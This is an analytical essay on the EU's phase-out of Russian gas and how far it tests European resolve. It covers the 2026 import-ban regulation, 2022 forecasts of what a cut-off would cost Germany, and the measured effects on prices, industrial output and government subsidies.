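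The European Parliament backed the phase-out of Russian gas imports by 500 votes to 120, with 32 abstentions, according to its press release *EU to phase out imports of Russian gas*. EU governments approved the law on 26 January 2026 by 24 votes to 2, as Hoisch and Norways report. Hungary and Slovakia, which feared for their energy supply, voted against, and Bulgaria abstained. A diplomat quoted in Bulgarian National Radio's *Bulgaria abstains in EU vote on complete ban of Russian gas imports* (2026) said Bulgaria wanted protection against Russian claims because it is obliged to carry Russian gas onward to Serbia, Hungary and Slovakia.

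The ban's legal basis also makes it harder to undo. EU economic sanctions on Russia expire every six months unless all 27 governments renew them, so one government can end them by withholding its vote. In January 2025, Hungary held up a renewal until it had assurances about energy supplies. The gas regulation has no expiry date. To repeal it, the Commission would have to propose a new law, and Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, at least 15 of the 27, would have to pass it.

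A permanent law also helps companies get out of their contracts. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU approves plan to phase out Russian gas imports by 2028* (2025) notes that Gazprom's contracts with Slovakia and Hungary run until 2034 and 2036. An importer that just stopped buying would owe Gazprom compensation. The regulation defines the ban as a sovereign act beyond importers' control so that they can claim force majeure, which excuses a company from a contract when an outside event prevents it from performing.

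The ban depends on when a buyer signed a contract and how the gas arrives.

| Type of purchase | LNG | Pipeline gas |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed after 17 June 2025 | 18 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 |
| Older contracts of up to one year | 25 April 2026 | 17 June 2026 |
| Older contracts of more than one year | 1 January 2027 | 30 September 2027, or 1 November 2027 where gas storage is too low |

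The cut-off is 17 June 2025, the day the Commission published its proposal, which kept companies from signing new contracts just to qualify for the longer deadlines. Landlocked countries that lost their original supply route may use short-term contracts until the pipeline deadline. If a country declares a gas emergency, the Commission can suspend the ban there for up to four weeks, renewable while the emergency lasts. Companies that break the rules face maximum fines of at least €40 million, 3.5% of worldwide turnover or 300% of the value of the transaction.

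Enforcement will be hardest in south-eastern Europe. Gas from Azerbaijan, Turkey and Russia mixes in the pipelines that enter Bulgaria at Strandzha 1, and customs officers must treat all of it as Russian unless the importer proves otherwise. OSW warns that Turkish or Azerbaijani companies could still resell Russian gas, and that Hungary and Slovakia may apply the law half-heartedly.

Hungary's foreign minister at the time, Péter Szijjártó, called the legal basis "a legal trick" that disguised a sanction as trade policy. He has a point about the motive, since the Commission clearly wanted to avoid a veto. If the EU's Court of Justice agreed and annulled the regulation, the ban on pipeline gas would end, but LNG would still be banned under the separate sanctions.

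The legal basis also limits what the text can reveal about European resolve. The legislators argued in the preamble that the ban serves Europe's own interest because buying from Russia makes its supply less secure. They could hardly have written that Europe was accepting a loss to punish Russia, because the law would then have looked like a sanction. They also expected the loss to be small. The Commission had forecast a "limited impact on energy prices" if the ban came in stages, and had judged that importers could replace the remaining gas without significant economic harm. A government's vote for this ban therefore doesn't show that it would vote for an expensive one.

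### The rush before the deadline

Russian gas imports rose once the law was in place. At the start of July, Euronews' *Russian gas imports rise despite EU phase-out* (2026) reported that LNG was arriving mainly through Spain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, while pipeline gas went to Hungary, Slovakia and Greece. Fakti.bg's *The Times* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, gives figures from ACER, the EU agency that brings together national energy regulators. From January to May, pipeline imports were 7% higher and LNG imports 11% higher than a year earlier. After the first restrictions took effect, LNG deliveries were up 17% year on year. ACER attributes this to buyers speeding up deliveries under old contracts before the stricter bans began, and to uncertainty in the world LNG market.

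The LNG comes from Yamal, a plant in the Russian Arctic. *The EU's Russian Gas Ban Is Coming* (Kirk, 2026), an opinion article by a campaigner at the German environmental group Urgewald, calculates that the EU took four of every five tonnes Yamal shipped between January and October. UNN reports that this came to 12.89 million tonnes, 6.3% more than in the same months of 2025. Deliveries fell by 11% from September to October, then recovered in November. UNN counts 10 shipments in October and 17 in November. *Endspurt vor dem Stopp* (Euronews, 2 December 2026) reports more than twenty over the two months.

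Russia has threatened to stop these sales itself. Putin said that it could leave the European market early and send the gas to more interested buyers, according to *Europe stops importing Russian LNG on short-term contracts* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. By early December it had not done so, and its alternatives look limited. Novatek, which runs Yamal, has a new contract to sell Vietnam about 500,000 tonnes a year, less than half of what the EU received in November alone. Yamal also depends on a small fleet of icebreaking tankers, and a voyage to Asia takes them much longer than one to Europe. In 2022 Russia could withhold gas and still earn more, because prices rose so much. It would struggle to repeat that with LNG that it can send to few other places.

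Two disputes could still weaken the ban. Slovakia has gone to court to overturn it, though under EU law the ban stays in force unless the judges suspend it. Companies with long-term contracts have also fought for the right to sell Russian LNG outside Europe. In June 2026 the Commission told a shipping broker in a letter that EU companies could not trade it, wherever the buyer was. MarineLink's *EU Commission clarifies all Russian LNG trade is banned from 2027* (2026) reports that three companies hold long-term contracts: TotalEnergies of France, Naturgy of Spain and SEFE of Germany. SEFE was once a Gazprom subsidiary and now belongs to the German state. By November, according to Kirk, EU governments had agreed to let some shipments go to buyers outside the EU under pre-war contracts.

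The exception works against the purpose of the sanctions because it lets Yamal keep some of its customers and European companies keep some of their profits. But it does not bring Russian gas into Europe, so governments reduced the ban's cost to their companies without reducing it for their consumers.

The Commission says it will phase out Russian gas however the war ends. *EU Says Russian Gas Phase-Out Will Stand Regardless of Ukraine War* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that officials repeated this on 28 October, after Reuters had reported that American and Russian officials were discussing an American investor for Nord Stream. An energy spokesperson said of the pipeline that it was "not for us to decide whether it will be functioning", but that EU law ruled out new imports of Russian gas. A sanction usually ends when the target does what the sender wants. A ban that outlasts the war gives Russia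 no reason to make peace, and it makes better sense as protection against a supplier Europe no longer trusts.

### High prices in late 2026

Energy became much more expensive between the vote on the ban and its most important deadline. Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, cost $109.58 a barrel at the end of October 2026, according to the market ticker above Caldero's *EU Russian Gas Phase-Out 2027 Explained* (2026). Super Biznes' *Wydali prawie 9 mld euro na rosyjski gaz* (2026), a Polish report based on the German magazine Der Spiegel, attributes high gas prices to the American and Israeli war with Iran and the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Before the war, tankers carried about a fifth of the world's oil and much of its LNG through the strait, so the blockade is very probably the main reason for the high oil price too. Europe's sanctions on Russia were years old by then, so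 they cannot explain a sudden rise.

The higher prices gave opponents of the ban a better argument. Super Biznes reports that the head of Eni was among those who called for a delay, and that Brussels meant to keep the date. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, cited reports in October that European gas stores were historically low. The gas ban has become a better test of resolve than it was in January, because governments now expect it to cost more. It is still an imperfect test, because keeping the date required no action, while a delay would have needed a new law or a declared emergency. The governments that wrote the ban had made it hard to postpone, which made it easier to resist pressure for a delay in the autumn of 2026.

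The EU's position on oil softened. The European Commission had promised to propose a law in early 2026 that would end Russian oil imports by the end of 2027. By August it was describing itself as "committed to further advancing" the phase-out and had dropped the date for a proposal. Expensive oil is one plausible reason. Another is opposition from Hungary and Slovakia, which began before the price rose.

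The United States could also have intervened. According to UNIAN, an American law required the Trump administration to list, by 18 October, the ships that carry Russian LNG. Those ships would then face sanctions unless the president made exceptions. Yamal's deliveries to Europe rose in November, so American sanctions had evidently not stopped the trade.

### Did Europe give up Russian gas?

The table sets out the main decisions. The last column gives the loss that European governments had reason to expect at the time.

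| Measure | Date | Who decided | Exemptions | Expected cost to Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to Nord Stream 2 | 22 February 2022 | Germany | Nord Stream 1 | No current supply; loans at risk |
| Financial sanctions | February to March 2022 | EU and allies | Banks that handled energy payments | Lost trade and a risk of retaliation |
| Payment in roubles, then cut-offs | 31 March to June 2022 | Russia | Buyers who accepted the terms | Loss of supply for those who refused |
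| Coal ban | 8 April 2022, in force from August | EU | Existing contracts until August | Dearer coal from other exporters |
| Oil ban | 3 June 2022, in force from December | EU | Pipeline crude; Bulgaria until the end of 2024 | Dearer oil, with six months to adjust |
| Nord Stream 1 cuts | June to 31 August 2022 | Russia | None | Very high prices and possible rationing |
| Oil price cap | 5 December 2022 | G7, EU and Australia | Oil sold at or below the cap | Small by design |
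| End of transit through Ukraine | 1 January 2025 | Ukraine | None | Small except for a few countries |
| LNG ban in the 19th package | October 2025 | EU, unanimously | Long-term contracts until 2027 | Small, with over a year to adjust |
| Ban on all Russian gas | 26 January 2026 | EU, by 24 votes to 2 | Older contracts, emergencies | "Limited" effect on prices |

According to OSW, the EU imported more than 167 billion cubic metres of Russian gas in 2021, somewhat more than the IEA reports. TASS puts deliveries in 2025 at 38 billion, just over half of it LNG. Imports had therefore fallen by more than three quarters before the EU's own import bans took effect. Those bans can remove at most the remaining 23%, and most of that was still legal on 2 December 2026.

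Some of the earlier fall was Europe's choice. Lithuania stopped buying Russian gas for its own use in April 2022, and Estonia and Latvia later passed national bans. Poland was already preparing to let its contract with Gazprom lapse at the end of 2022. The companies that refused to pay in roubles knew they might lose their supply. But the government of Germany, by far the largest customer, rejected an embargo in spring 2022 while economists argued over what one would cost. Germany was still buying all the gas that Nord Stream 1 delivered when Gazprom closed the pipeline.

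Europe chose to give up Russian coal and most Russian oil, but it lost most of its Russian gas because of Russia's own decisions. European governments refused to lift sanctions to get the gas back, and the summer of 2022 is the best evidence of that refusal. Until the pipeline explosions of 26 September, Gazprom could have restored the flow through Nord Stream 1 within days, so a concession might have brought relief before winter. Afterwards, most of the capacity Russia could still use ran through Poland and Ukraine, which had strong reasons to obstruct a deal. Germany then had less to gain from conceding, so refusing took less resolve.

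## Economic forecasts: what a gas cut-off was expected to cost

In the spring of 2022, economists forecast that losing Russian gas would cost Germany anywhere from well under 1% to about 12% of a year's output. Resolve has to be judged against the loss that ministers expected, so Germany's refusal to ban the gas is stronger evidence of weak resolve if they believed the low forecasts than if they believed the high ones.

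In April 2022, the German government rejected an immediate embargo and planned to stop buying Russian coal and oil by the end of 2022 and gas by the end of 2024 (Krebs 2022, *Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports*).

### The "What if?" study

Nine economists published the best-known low forecast, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022), on 7 March, less than two weeks after the invasion. They estimated that a sudden end to Russian energy imports would cost Germany between 0.5% and 3% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in the first year. In their retrospective, Moll and colleagues give the range as 1–3%. The German Research Foundation, which distributes public money, funded the research group that published the study.

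The economists assumed that other suppliers could replace only 5 points of Russia's 55% share of Germany's gas within a year, which would leave a gap of 50%. Power stations could burn coal instead, which would free almost another 20 points. Households, services and industry would then have to manage with about 30% less gas, equal to 8% of all the energy Germany used. They expected little trouble in replacing Russian oil and coal.

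They then estimated the damage in two ways. A detailed model of trade between 30 industries in 40 countries gave a loss of only 0.2–0.3%, or €80 to €120 per person. They didn't fully trust the model's assumptions, so they also ran a much simpler and more pessimistic calculation, in which a 30% gas shortage cost 2.2% of GDP, or up to €1,000 per person. They rounded this up to 3% because they had left out some knock-on effects, above all the jobs lost when households with high energy bills spend less on other things. Two of the nine worked at the ifo Institute in Munich, which put the highest estimate in the headline of its press release, *Stopping Russian Energy Imports Could Cost Germany 3 Percent of Annual Economic Output* (2022).

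### Why a little flexibility matters so much

The low forecasts depend on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily users can replace one input with others when it becomes scarce. An elasticity of zero means they can't replace it. A bakery whose ovens run only on gas has an elasticity close to zero this week, but a higher one by next year if it can buy electric ovens.

Moll and colleagues show the effect with a standard production function, a formula that relates an economy's output to its inputs. Let *a* be the share of gas in the value of output, *g* the fraction of the usual gas supply that remains, and *e* the elasticity. If all other inputs stay the same, output as a fraction of its old level is

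*Y* = [*a* × *g*<sup>−*k*</sup> + (1 − *a*)]<sup>−1/*k*</sup>, where *k* = (1 − *e*) / *e*

Gas made up about 1% of German national spending, so *a* is 0.01. If the supply falls by 20% and the elasticity is 0.05, then *g* is 0.8 and *k* is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Raising 0.8 to the power −19 gives 69.4, and multiplying by 0.01 gives 0.694. Adding 0.99 gives 1.684, and raising that to the power −1/19 gives 0.973, so output falls by 2.7%.

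The formula doesn't work when the elasticity is exactly zero. In that case, the economy uses gas and everything else in fixed proportions, so losing a fifth of the gas leaves a fifth of the workers and machines idle. Output falls by 20%, however little the gas cost.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if gas is 1% of the economy | Output lost if gas is 2% of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
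| 0.05 | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Bachmann and colleagues used an elasticity of 0.1 in their pessimistic calculation. Short-run estimates for natural gas in the research they reviewed averaged about 0.18, but that research mostly covered much smaller disruptions. They admitted that nobody could measure the elasticity well for a shock this large.

Even 0.05 is a severe assumption. With that value, the same formula implies that the price of gas would rise about fiftyfold and that gas would take up some 41% of the value of output, up from 1%. The economists checked their own forecast in a similar way, using an approximation in which the percentage loss is roughly the size of the gas cut, measured in logarithms, times the average of the gas share of national spending before and after the cut. A 30% cut is 0.36 in logarithms. If the share rises from 1.2% to 4.8%, the average is 3% and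 the loss is about 1%. For a loss of 8%, the share would have to rise to more than 40%.

The check assumes that prices decide who gets the gas. In a severe shortage, Germany's emergency plan would have let the Federal Network Agency, the energy regulator, allocate it instead. Officials can't easily tell which factories would lose least by going without gas, so rationing could have caused a large loss without a huge rise in the gas price.

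### How other economists reached 6% to 12%

Krebs, an economist at the University of Mannheim, wrote a forecast in April and revised it in July. In his forecast, the shortage before any savings was 290 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 32% of a year's gas, compared with 50% in "What if?". He assumed that power stations could save 105 TWh and buildings 55 TWh. Industry would have to give up the remaining 130 TWh, or 53% of its gas.

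Krebs then assumed that six gas-intensive industries, including chemicals, metals and glass, could replace very little of the lost gas in the short run. Their lost production alone would cost 1.6% of GDP. Their customers would also run out of materials. Based on earlier research on supply chains, Krebs judged that the total loss would be two to five times the direct loss, or 3.2–8% of GDP. Weaker spending would take off another 2–4 percentage points, for a total of 5.2–12%. In a milder scenario, in which Germany found more gas abroad, the supply-side loss was 1.2–3%, similar to the estimate in "What if?".

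The two studies therefore disagreed mainly about what would happen when a factory stopped production. Krebs argued that German industry made specialised materials that its customers couldn't quickly buy elsewhere. Bachmann and colleagues thought many customers could import the products instead. A firm that needs ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to make, can buy it from a country where gas is cheap. The German ammonia plant still loses its business, but its customers stay open.

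Both studies underestimated how much replacement gas Germany would find. Krebs's main scenario allowed for extra supplies worth 15% of annual consumption, and "What if?" allowed for 5%. In the nine months from July 2022, Germany replaced about a third of its usual consumption with gas from other countries.

Several high forecasts came from organisations with a stake in the decision. Moll and colleagues list who paid for them.

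| Forecast | Who paid for it | Largest loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| Bachmann and colleagues | Public research funds | 3% |
| Bundesbank, Germany's central bank | The bank itself | 5.1% |
| IMK, an economic research institute | Mostly the trade union federation DGB | 6% |
| Krebs | DGB | 12% |
| Prognos, a consultancy | A business association | 12.7% |

IMK used a large macroeconomic model, of the kind central banks use, to estimate how an embargo would reduce spending. Moll and colleagues accuse the interest groups of paying for studies with extreme assumptions, which made the range of estimates so wide that politicians could dismiss them all. Moll and colleagues are hardly neutral, since two of them co-wrote "What if?". But most academic economists in a survey that spring also expected a loss of no more than 5%, although they were asked to assume well-designed government support.

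Money can't be the whole explanation, because official advisers were worried too. Berger, Bialek and colleagues (2022) considered the loss of all Russian energy in *A potential sudden stop of energy imports from Russia*, a paper from the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government. According to a summary by IMFS, a research institute in Frankfurt, they concluded that it could reduce output about as much as the financial crisis or the pandemic did. Those crises gave Germany its two worst economic years since the Second World War. Krebs puts the falls in GDP at 5.6% in 2009 and 4.9% in 2020.

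### What the government believed

Chancellor Olaf Scholz rejected the low forecasts on a television talk show on 27 March. He said it was "honestly irresponsible to calculate around with some mathematical models" that didn't really work. He added that everyone he knew in business was certain a cut-off would shut down whole branches of industry.

Four days later Martin Brudermüller, chief executive of the chemicals company BASF, asked in a newspaper interview, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" BASF sounded calmer when it spoke to investors. *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (Hassan, 2023), a conference commentary on the retrospective, quotes BASF's earnings call of 29 April, in which executives described preparations to replace natural gas. The company later told investors that its huge plant at Ludwigshafen could keep running on 50% of its maximum gas demand.

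Brudermüller had reason to worry about BASF. In Krebs's main scenario, industry would have kept only 47% of its gas, slightly less than BASF's Ludwigshafen plant needed. But the harm to BASF would not have represented the harm to the whole country, and the company had an obvious interest in keeping the cheap Russian gas on which it had built its business. Moll and colleagues write that ministers mostly took advice from industries in this position, partly because they wanted to know what would happen in the factories.

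Scholz made up his mind before Krebs had written his forecast, so the 12% figure can't have persuaded him. His fear seems to have come from companies and unions. By 4 May his chief economic adviser, Jörg Kukies, was saying that nobody would ever be able to tell whether the effect was 2% or 10% of GDP, so the government was taking a pragmatic middle course.

### Could Germany have managed an embargo in April?

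Moll and colleagues later calculated what would have happened if Russian gas had stopped on 1 April 2022. Between April and August, Germany received about 100 TWh of Russian gas for its own use or storage, about 40% of its storage capacity of 246 TWh. At the end of the following winter, its stores still held about 160 TWh (65% of capacity). Without the Russian gas, they would have held about 60 TWh (25%), which is above the record low of 35 TWh in March 2018.

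The stores wouldn't have run out earlier in the year either, because an April embargo would have begun just as the heating season ended, and Germans use about three times as much gas in winter as in summer. Russia delivered little from June onwards, so Germany would have lost two months of normal deliveries to the embargo.

Moll and colleagues consider 25% a minimum. They assumed that German consumption stayed at its actual level, but an earlier shortage would probably have made people save more. They calculate that using 2% less gas would have added another 20 TWh. European gas storage was also so full that autumn that tankers queued offshore, unable to unload.

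By temperature alone, the winter was slightly colder than the average of the previous four, although many people credited mild weather with Germany's escape. 2022 as a whole was a little milder than the long-term warming trend would suggest, but Moll and colleagues estimate that this saved only 18 TWh, less than 13% of the total reduction in gas use. By their figures, a year as cold as 2021 would have added about 61 TWh to consumption, as much as would have been left in storage at the end of the winter after an April embargo. Germany would then have needed further savings or imports to avoid a shortage.

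World gas supply is harder to judge. Asian countries imported about a fifth less LNG in 2022, which left more for Europe. High prices may have pushed them out of the market, or China's slow recovery from the pandemic may have reduced its demand regardless of price. Moll and colleagues couldn't separate the two causes. Europe also had bad luck, because a fire closed a large American export terminal from June 2022 until the following February, and drought and faults in French nuclear reactors forced power stations to keep burning gas. Moll and colleagues conclude that Europe was unlucky on balance.

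Another problem with the storage calculation is that it removes Russian gas from Germany but leaves deliveries from everywhere else unchanged. In an EU-wide embargo, countries such as Austria, which in reality kept receiving Russian gas, would have competed with Germany for Norwegian gas and tanker shipments. Moll and colleagues accept that an earlier stop would probably have raised prices sooner or further, and that this would have cost more. *Sudden Stop* (2024), a statistical study of the German gas market, found that shortages had large and lasting effects on prices but usually moderate effects on output.

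Hassan thought Moll and colleagues had been right, but stressed that their forecast depended on governments letting high prices reach the people who could save gas, something they have often failed to do. Germany paid households and firms a lump sum based on their past use, so they kept the full benefit of using less. A simple price cap would have weakened the incentive to save. Hassan also credited the pipeline connections that European countries had built since 2015, which let gas that arrived in one country reach another.

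The forecast loss for Austria depended heavily on whether EU countries cooperated. *Economic impacts of a drastic gas supply shock and short-term mitigation strategies* (Pichler, Hurt and colleagues, 2024) considered a complete stop in Russian deliveries on 1 June 2022, which would have removed 80% of Austria's gas. It estimated that Austria's output would fall by 1.7% over the next two months if EU countries shared the shortage equally, and by 8.4% if each country bought what it could for itself. A minister who rejected a forecast of 2% in March 2022 may simply have doubted that 27 governments would cooperate.

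The retrospective makes a good case that Germany could have survived an embargo, but it depends on facts nobody had in March 2022. Berger and colleagues report that EU gas stores were only about a quarter full in mid-March, and Gazprom's only 13% full. Even Bachmann and colleagues warned that Germany might not be able to refill its stores after an immediate embargo, which could make the cost "considerably higher" and give Russia more leverage.

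### What the refusal says about resolve

German GDP was about €3.4 trillion, so the range Kukies gave ran from roughly €70 billion to €340 billion. Suppose ministers thought an embargo would make a Russian withdrawal 20 percentage points more likely. If they expected to lose €70 billion, their refusal means that a withdrawal was worth less than €350 billion to them. If they expected to lose €340 billion, it means only that a withdrawal was worth less than €1.7 trillion, which is consistent with caring a great deal about Ukraine. Judging by what Scholz and Kukies said publicly, the government feared a very large loss and was nearer the second case.

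The government's fear may have been partly self-serving. A government that doesn't want to pay for an embargo has a reason to believe people who say it would cost too much. The German government had a much lower estimate from independent economists within two weeks of the invasion. It could have commissioned its own study, or prepared for an embargo by paying people from March to save gas. Bachmann and colleagues had recommended immediate steps to save gas whether or not an embargo followed. Moll and colleagues found that the federal government had no programme for investment in saving gas, though it spent billions on new supplies.

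The same fear makes Germany's behaviour that summer more impressive. When Gazprom cut the flow through Nord Stream 1 in June, the government moved to the second of the three levels of its gas emergency plan, so it clearly still expected trouble, but it kept the sanctions anyway. But Krebs wrote in July that a severe shortage in industry was less likely than it had been in April. Germany therefore probably risked a smaller loss by defying Russia in the summer than the one it had refused to impose on itself in the spring.

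## Measured costs: prices, output and public spending after 2022

When Nord Stream 1 stopped at the end of August 2022, Germany entered the heating season without Russian gas, which had made up more than half of its supply. The German economy didn't collapse, but gas became far more expensive, some industries shrank for years, and governments across Europe spent heavily to keep households from paying the full price.

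### How Germany managed without Russian gas

Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany used about 20% less gas than in the same months of the previous three years. Moll and colleagues break the saving down by type of user.

| User | Usual use, July to March (TWh) | Use in 2022/23 (TWh) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 373 | 276 | −26% |
| Households and small businesses | 339 | 281 | −17% |
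| Power stations | 87 | 85 | −2% |
| Total | 799 | 642 | −20% |

Factories made the largest cut in gas use, partly by buying gas-intensive goods instead of making them. BASF sharply reduced ammonia production at Ludwigshafen and supplied itself from its plants abroad, including in the United States, where gas was much cheaper. Other firms changed fuel, and at least one glassmaker switched its furnaces from gas to oil. Only about 300 products account for some 90% of German industry's gas use, and companies trade most of them on world markets. This made it easier for German manufacturers to find replacements when a domestic supplier cut production.

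Households saved gas mainly by heating less. Their use had already fallen below normal in March 2022, before most of them faced higher bills, so price can't be the only reason. Moll said in a Brookings podcast that wholesale gas prices rose about tenfold but household prices perhaps only doubled, because many people had long contracts. He thought solidarity with Ukraine and public appeals to get through the winter together also played a part, though nobody could yet say how large. Living in a colder home is a real loss, but GDP doesn't include it.

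Output in Germany's most energy-intensive industries, such as chemicals, metals and paper, fell by close to 20%. Output in the rest of industry fell only slightly, so the feared chain reaction from chemical plants short of gas to all of manufacturing didn't happen. GDP fell by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and stagnated for the first three quarters of 2023.

These figures make the highest forecasts implausible. If the cut-off had cost 12% of GDP, the economy would have been on course to grow by about 12% without it. The figures don't measure the cost of the cut-off directly, though, because the economy might have grown faster with Russian gas.

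GDP can also hide a loss, because it measures what a country produces, and a country can produce as much as before while paying much more for its imports. Germany's spending on gas rose from about 1% of national expenditure before the crisis to about 4% at its peak, even though the country used less gas. The extra money went to fuel, mostly from abroad, which left Germans with less to spend on other things.

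### German industry four years later

Output in Germany's energy-intensive industries was still 15.2% lower in March 2026 than in February 2022, the month of the invasion, according to *Energieintensive Industriezweige mit Produktionsrückgang um 15,2 %*, a May 2026 release from the Federal Statistical Office (Destatis).

| Branch | Output | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Glass, ceramics, cement and concrete | −25.0% | −6.4% |
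| Paper | −18.5% | −8.6% |
| Chemicals | −18.1% | −5.5% |
| Metals | −12.9% | −7.1% |
| Oil refining | +24.6% | +5.8% |
| All energy-intensive branches | −15.2% | −6.3% |

Oil refining made strong gains from January 2026, and the average would be worse without them. Job losses come to about 53,000 out of 848,000. Employment fell much less than output, which suggests many companies kept plants open at reduced rates, or at least kept their workers.

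German industry as a whole produced 9.5% less in March 2026 than in February 2022. Energy-intensive branches made up about a sixth of industrial output in 2015. If that share has stayed roughly the same, the rest of industry has shrunk by about 8%, although it had hardly declined by 2023. The timing of this later decline fits poorly with knock-on effects from expensive energy, which should have been strongest when gas was scarcest, though a delayed effect is possible. Fakti.bg's *German Industry Surprises with Production Growth* (2026) lists other pressures on German companies, including more expensive credit and Chinese competition.

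The loss of Russian gas therefore can't explain the whole decline of energy-intensive industry. If the problems that hurt the rest of industry hurt these branches equally, energy accounts for about 7 of the 15 percentage points. This estimate is rough, because higher energy prices also hurt the rest of industry and Chinese chemical companies compete with BASF.

The war with Iran has since made the effect of the 2022 energy shock harder to isolate. Destatis' *Producer prices in March 2026* (2026) reported that German industrial prices rose by 2.5% from February to March, the largest monthly increase since August 2022, but were still slightly lower than a year earlier. Destatis' *Produktion im September 2026* put energy-intensive output 3.5% lower in the third quarter than in the second. German GDP still grew by 0.2% in the third quarter, its fourth consecutive quarter of growth, supported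 by government investment in infrastructure and defence.

### Prices in the countries that imposed sanctions

Germany was one of many countries that imposed sanctions, and its neighbours depended on Russian energy to very different degrees. *Do Sanctions Backfire?* (Rios, Barba and Gianmoena, 2026) estimated the cost to 42 sanctioning countries by comparing them with 84 that had never sanctioned Russia, using data from 2000 to 2024. The data also covered Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, but the comparison excluded them.

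Prices rose almost everywhere after the pandemic, so a before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Rios and colleagues instead measured how closely each sender's prices had followed the average in the 84 other countries up to 2013, before any sanctions over Crimea. They used that relationship to predict what the sender's prices would have been after 2013 if it had never imposed sanctions. For example, if a country's prices usually rose half as fast as the others' average, and that average then rose by 20%, the predicted rise would be 10%. An actual rise of 16% would leave a gap of six percentage points.

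They calculated this gap for every year, then subtracted each country's average for 2019–2021 from its average for 2022–2024 to separate the effect of the 2022 escalation from any effect of earlier sanctions.

By this measure, consumer prices in the sanctioning countries were about 7.5% higher than they would otherwise have been. The effect was positive in 41 of the 42 countries and largest in Central and Eastern Europe. It stayed between roughly 6% and 11% when the economists changed the comparison countries or the way they modelled common shocks. They also applied the method to 500 random groups of countries that had imposed no sanctions, and only about 2% of the groups gave a result as extreme.

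The 7.5% is the swing in the senders' prices from about 5% below the model's prediction in 2019–2021 to about 2% above it in 2022–2024. It is correct only if prices would have stayed 5% below the prediction without the escalation, which is hard to check. If Europe's long period of low inflation was about to end anyway, part of the swing had nothing to do with Russia. The 2% gap in 2022–2024 is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

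The method may also underestimate the cost. The war raised fuel prices even in countries that imposed no sanctions, and the model treats the rise they shared with the sender countries as one that would have happened anyway. The estimate therefore covers only the extra rise in the sender countries.

Rios and colleagues found no robust loss of GDP per head in the countries that imposed sanctions. Their main estimate is a gain of 2.5%, but it ranges from about zero to 5% depending on the baseline years. GDP per head was below its predicted level in about a third of these countries, including Germany.

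Annual growth in GDP per head, by contrast, was 3.9 percentage points lower in the senders after 2022, again relative to 2019–2021. Three years of such losses would normally add up to a severe recession. The figure is probably so large because the senders had been growing unusually fast before 2022 compared with their predicted path, especially as they recovered from the pandemic. With 2021 alone as the baseline, the effect on GDP per head was almost exactly zero. The senders seem to have lost their earlier fast growth without falling behind where they had been in 2021.

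### Where the burden was heaviest

The same study tested whether the countries that had bought the most Russian energy suffered the most economic harm. It measured exposure as the value of a country's imports of Russian coal, oil and gas in 2018–2021 divided by its GDP. Among the senders, each extra standard deviation of exposure (roughly how far a typical country is from the average) was associated with prices about 2.2% higher after 2022 and annual growth 0.96 percentage points lower.

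In this second model, the extra price rise compared with countries that imposed no sanctions is about 6% for a sender with average exposure and about 8% for one a standard deviation above the average. More exposed senders also tended to have lower GDP per head, but that result changed with the method.

Governments had years after Russia seized Crimea to find other suppliers, so their exposure in 2018–2021 was partly a choice. The economists therefore repeated the test with imports from 2010–2013. The pattern was similar for prices and growth, which makes recent energy policy alone a less likely explanation.

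These estimates cover 39 countries. They leave out Austria, Poland and Germany, the largest buyer of Russian gas, because the trade data don't reliably record the gas those three imported by pipeline. They also weight each country equally, so a small Baltic state influences the average as much as France does.

The study's main limit is that it can't separate the sanctions from everything else that happened to these countries at the same time. Rios and colleagues describe 2022 as a bundle of events that included legal sanctions, Russian supply cuts, the search for new suppliers and government support. The bundle also includes the fear and disruption of a nearby war. For the 29 countries that sent weapons to Ukraine, they estimate a price rise of about 11%. Weapons deliveries can hardly have raised grocery prices that much, so these countries were probably more exposed to the war in other ways.

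The 7.5% therefore combines losses Europe chose with losses that Russia or the world market imposed, so it is not the cost of the EU's sanctions alone.

Hungary kept its Russian pipeline gas and its exemption from the oil ban, but this did not protect it from the crisis. Moll and colleagues note that its economy shrank for four quarters in a row from the third quarter of 2022, while most of the EU grew. The recession surely had other causes too, but a country that trades with the rest of Europe is also hurt by its neighbours' high energy prices.

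### How governments took over part of the bill

Governments began subsidising energy as prices rose in 2021, before the invasion. Bruegel, a research institute in Brussels, tracked the money they set aside from September 2021 to January 2023. The final version of its *National fiscal policy responses to the energy crisis* (2021) puts the total at €540 billion in the EU, including €158 billion (29%) in Germany. Adding Britain and Norway brings the total to €651 billion.

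Higher figures from earlier versions of Bruegel's estimate still circulate. Cyprus Mail's *Europe's spend on energy crisis nears 800 billion euros* (February 2023) reported €681 billion for the EU and nearly €270 billion for Germany. Germany had announced a €200 billion "Economic Defence Shield" in autumn 2022, and it was unclear how much of it to include. Bruegel cut the estimate in June 2023, after working through the measures in Germany's 2023 budget. Even the lower figures are allocations, and Bruegel's *The fiscal side of Europe's energy crisis* warned that governments might not have spent all of the money.

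The larger announcement still matters for judging resolve because it reflects what the government expected that winter. But prices fell, and Germany needed much less.

*EU (plus Norway and the U.K.) National Fiscal Policy Responses*, by the American energy research organisation EPRINC, puts an earlier total of €758 billion at 4.4% of the GDP of the countries covered. On the same basis, the final €651 billion would be about 3.8%, spread over 17 months. These sums are not a separate loss to add to the 7.5% rise in prices, because subsidies only move a cost from households to the public budget. The country's total loss is what it pays foreign suppliers, plus the goods it no longer makes and the heating people go without.

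Moll and colleagues illustrate Germany's main scheme with a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of gas a year. The price rises from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the yearly bill rises from €500 to €2,500. The scheme pays the household the difference between the new price and 12 cents on 80% of its past use, which comes to €1,040. The table compares this with an ordinary price cap of 12 cents.

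| Gas the household uses (kWh) | Bill without help | Bill with a 12-cent cap | Bill under the German scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | €2,500 | €1,200 | €1,460 |
| 8,000 | €2,000 | €960 | €960 |
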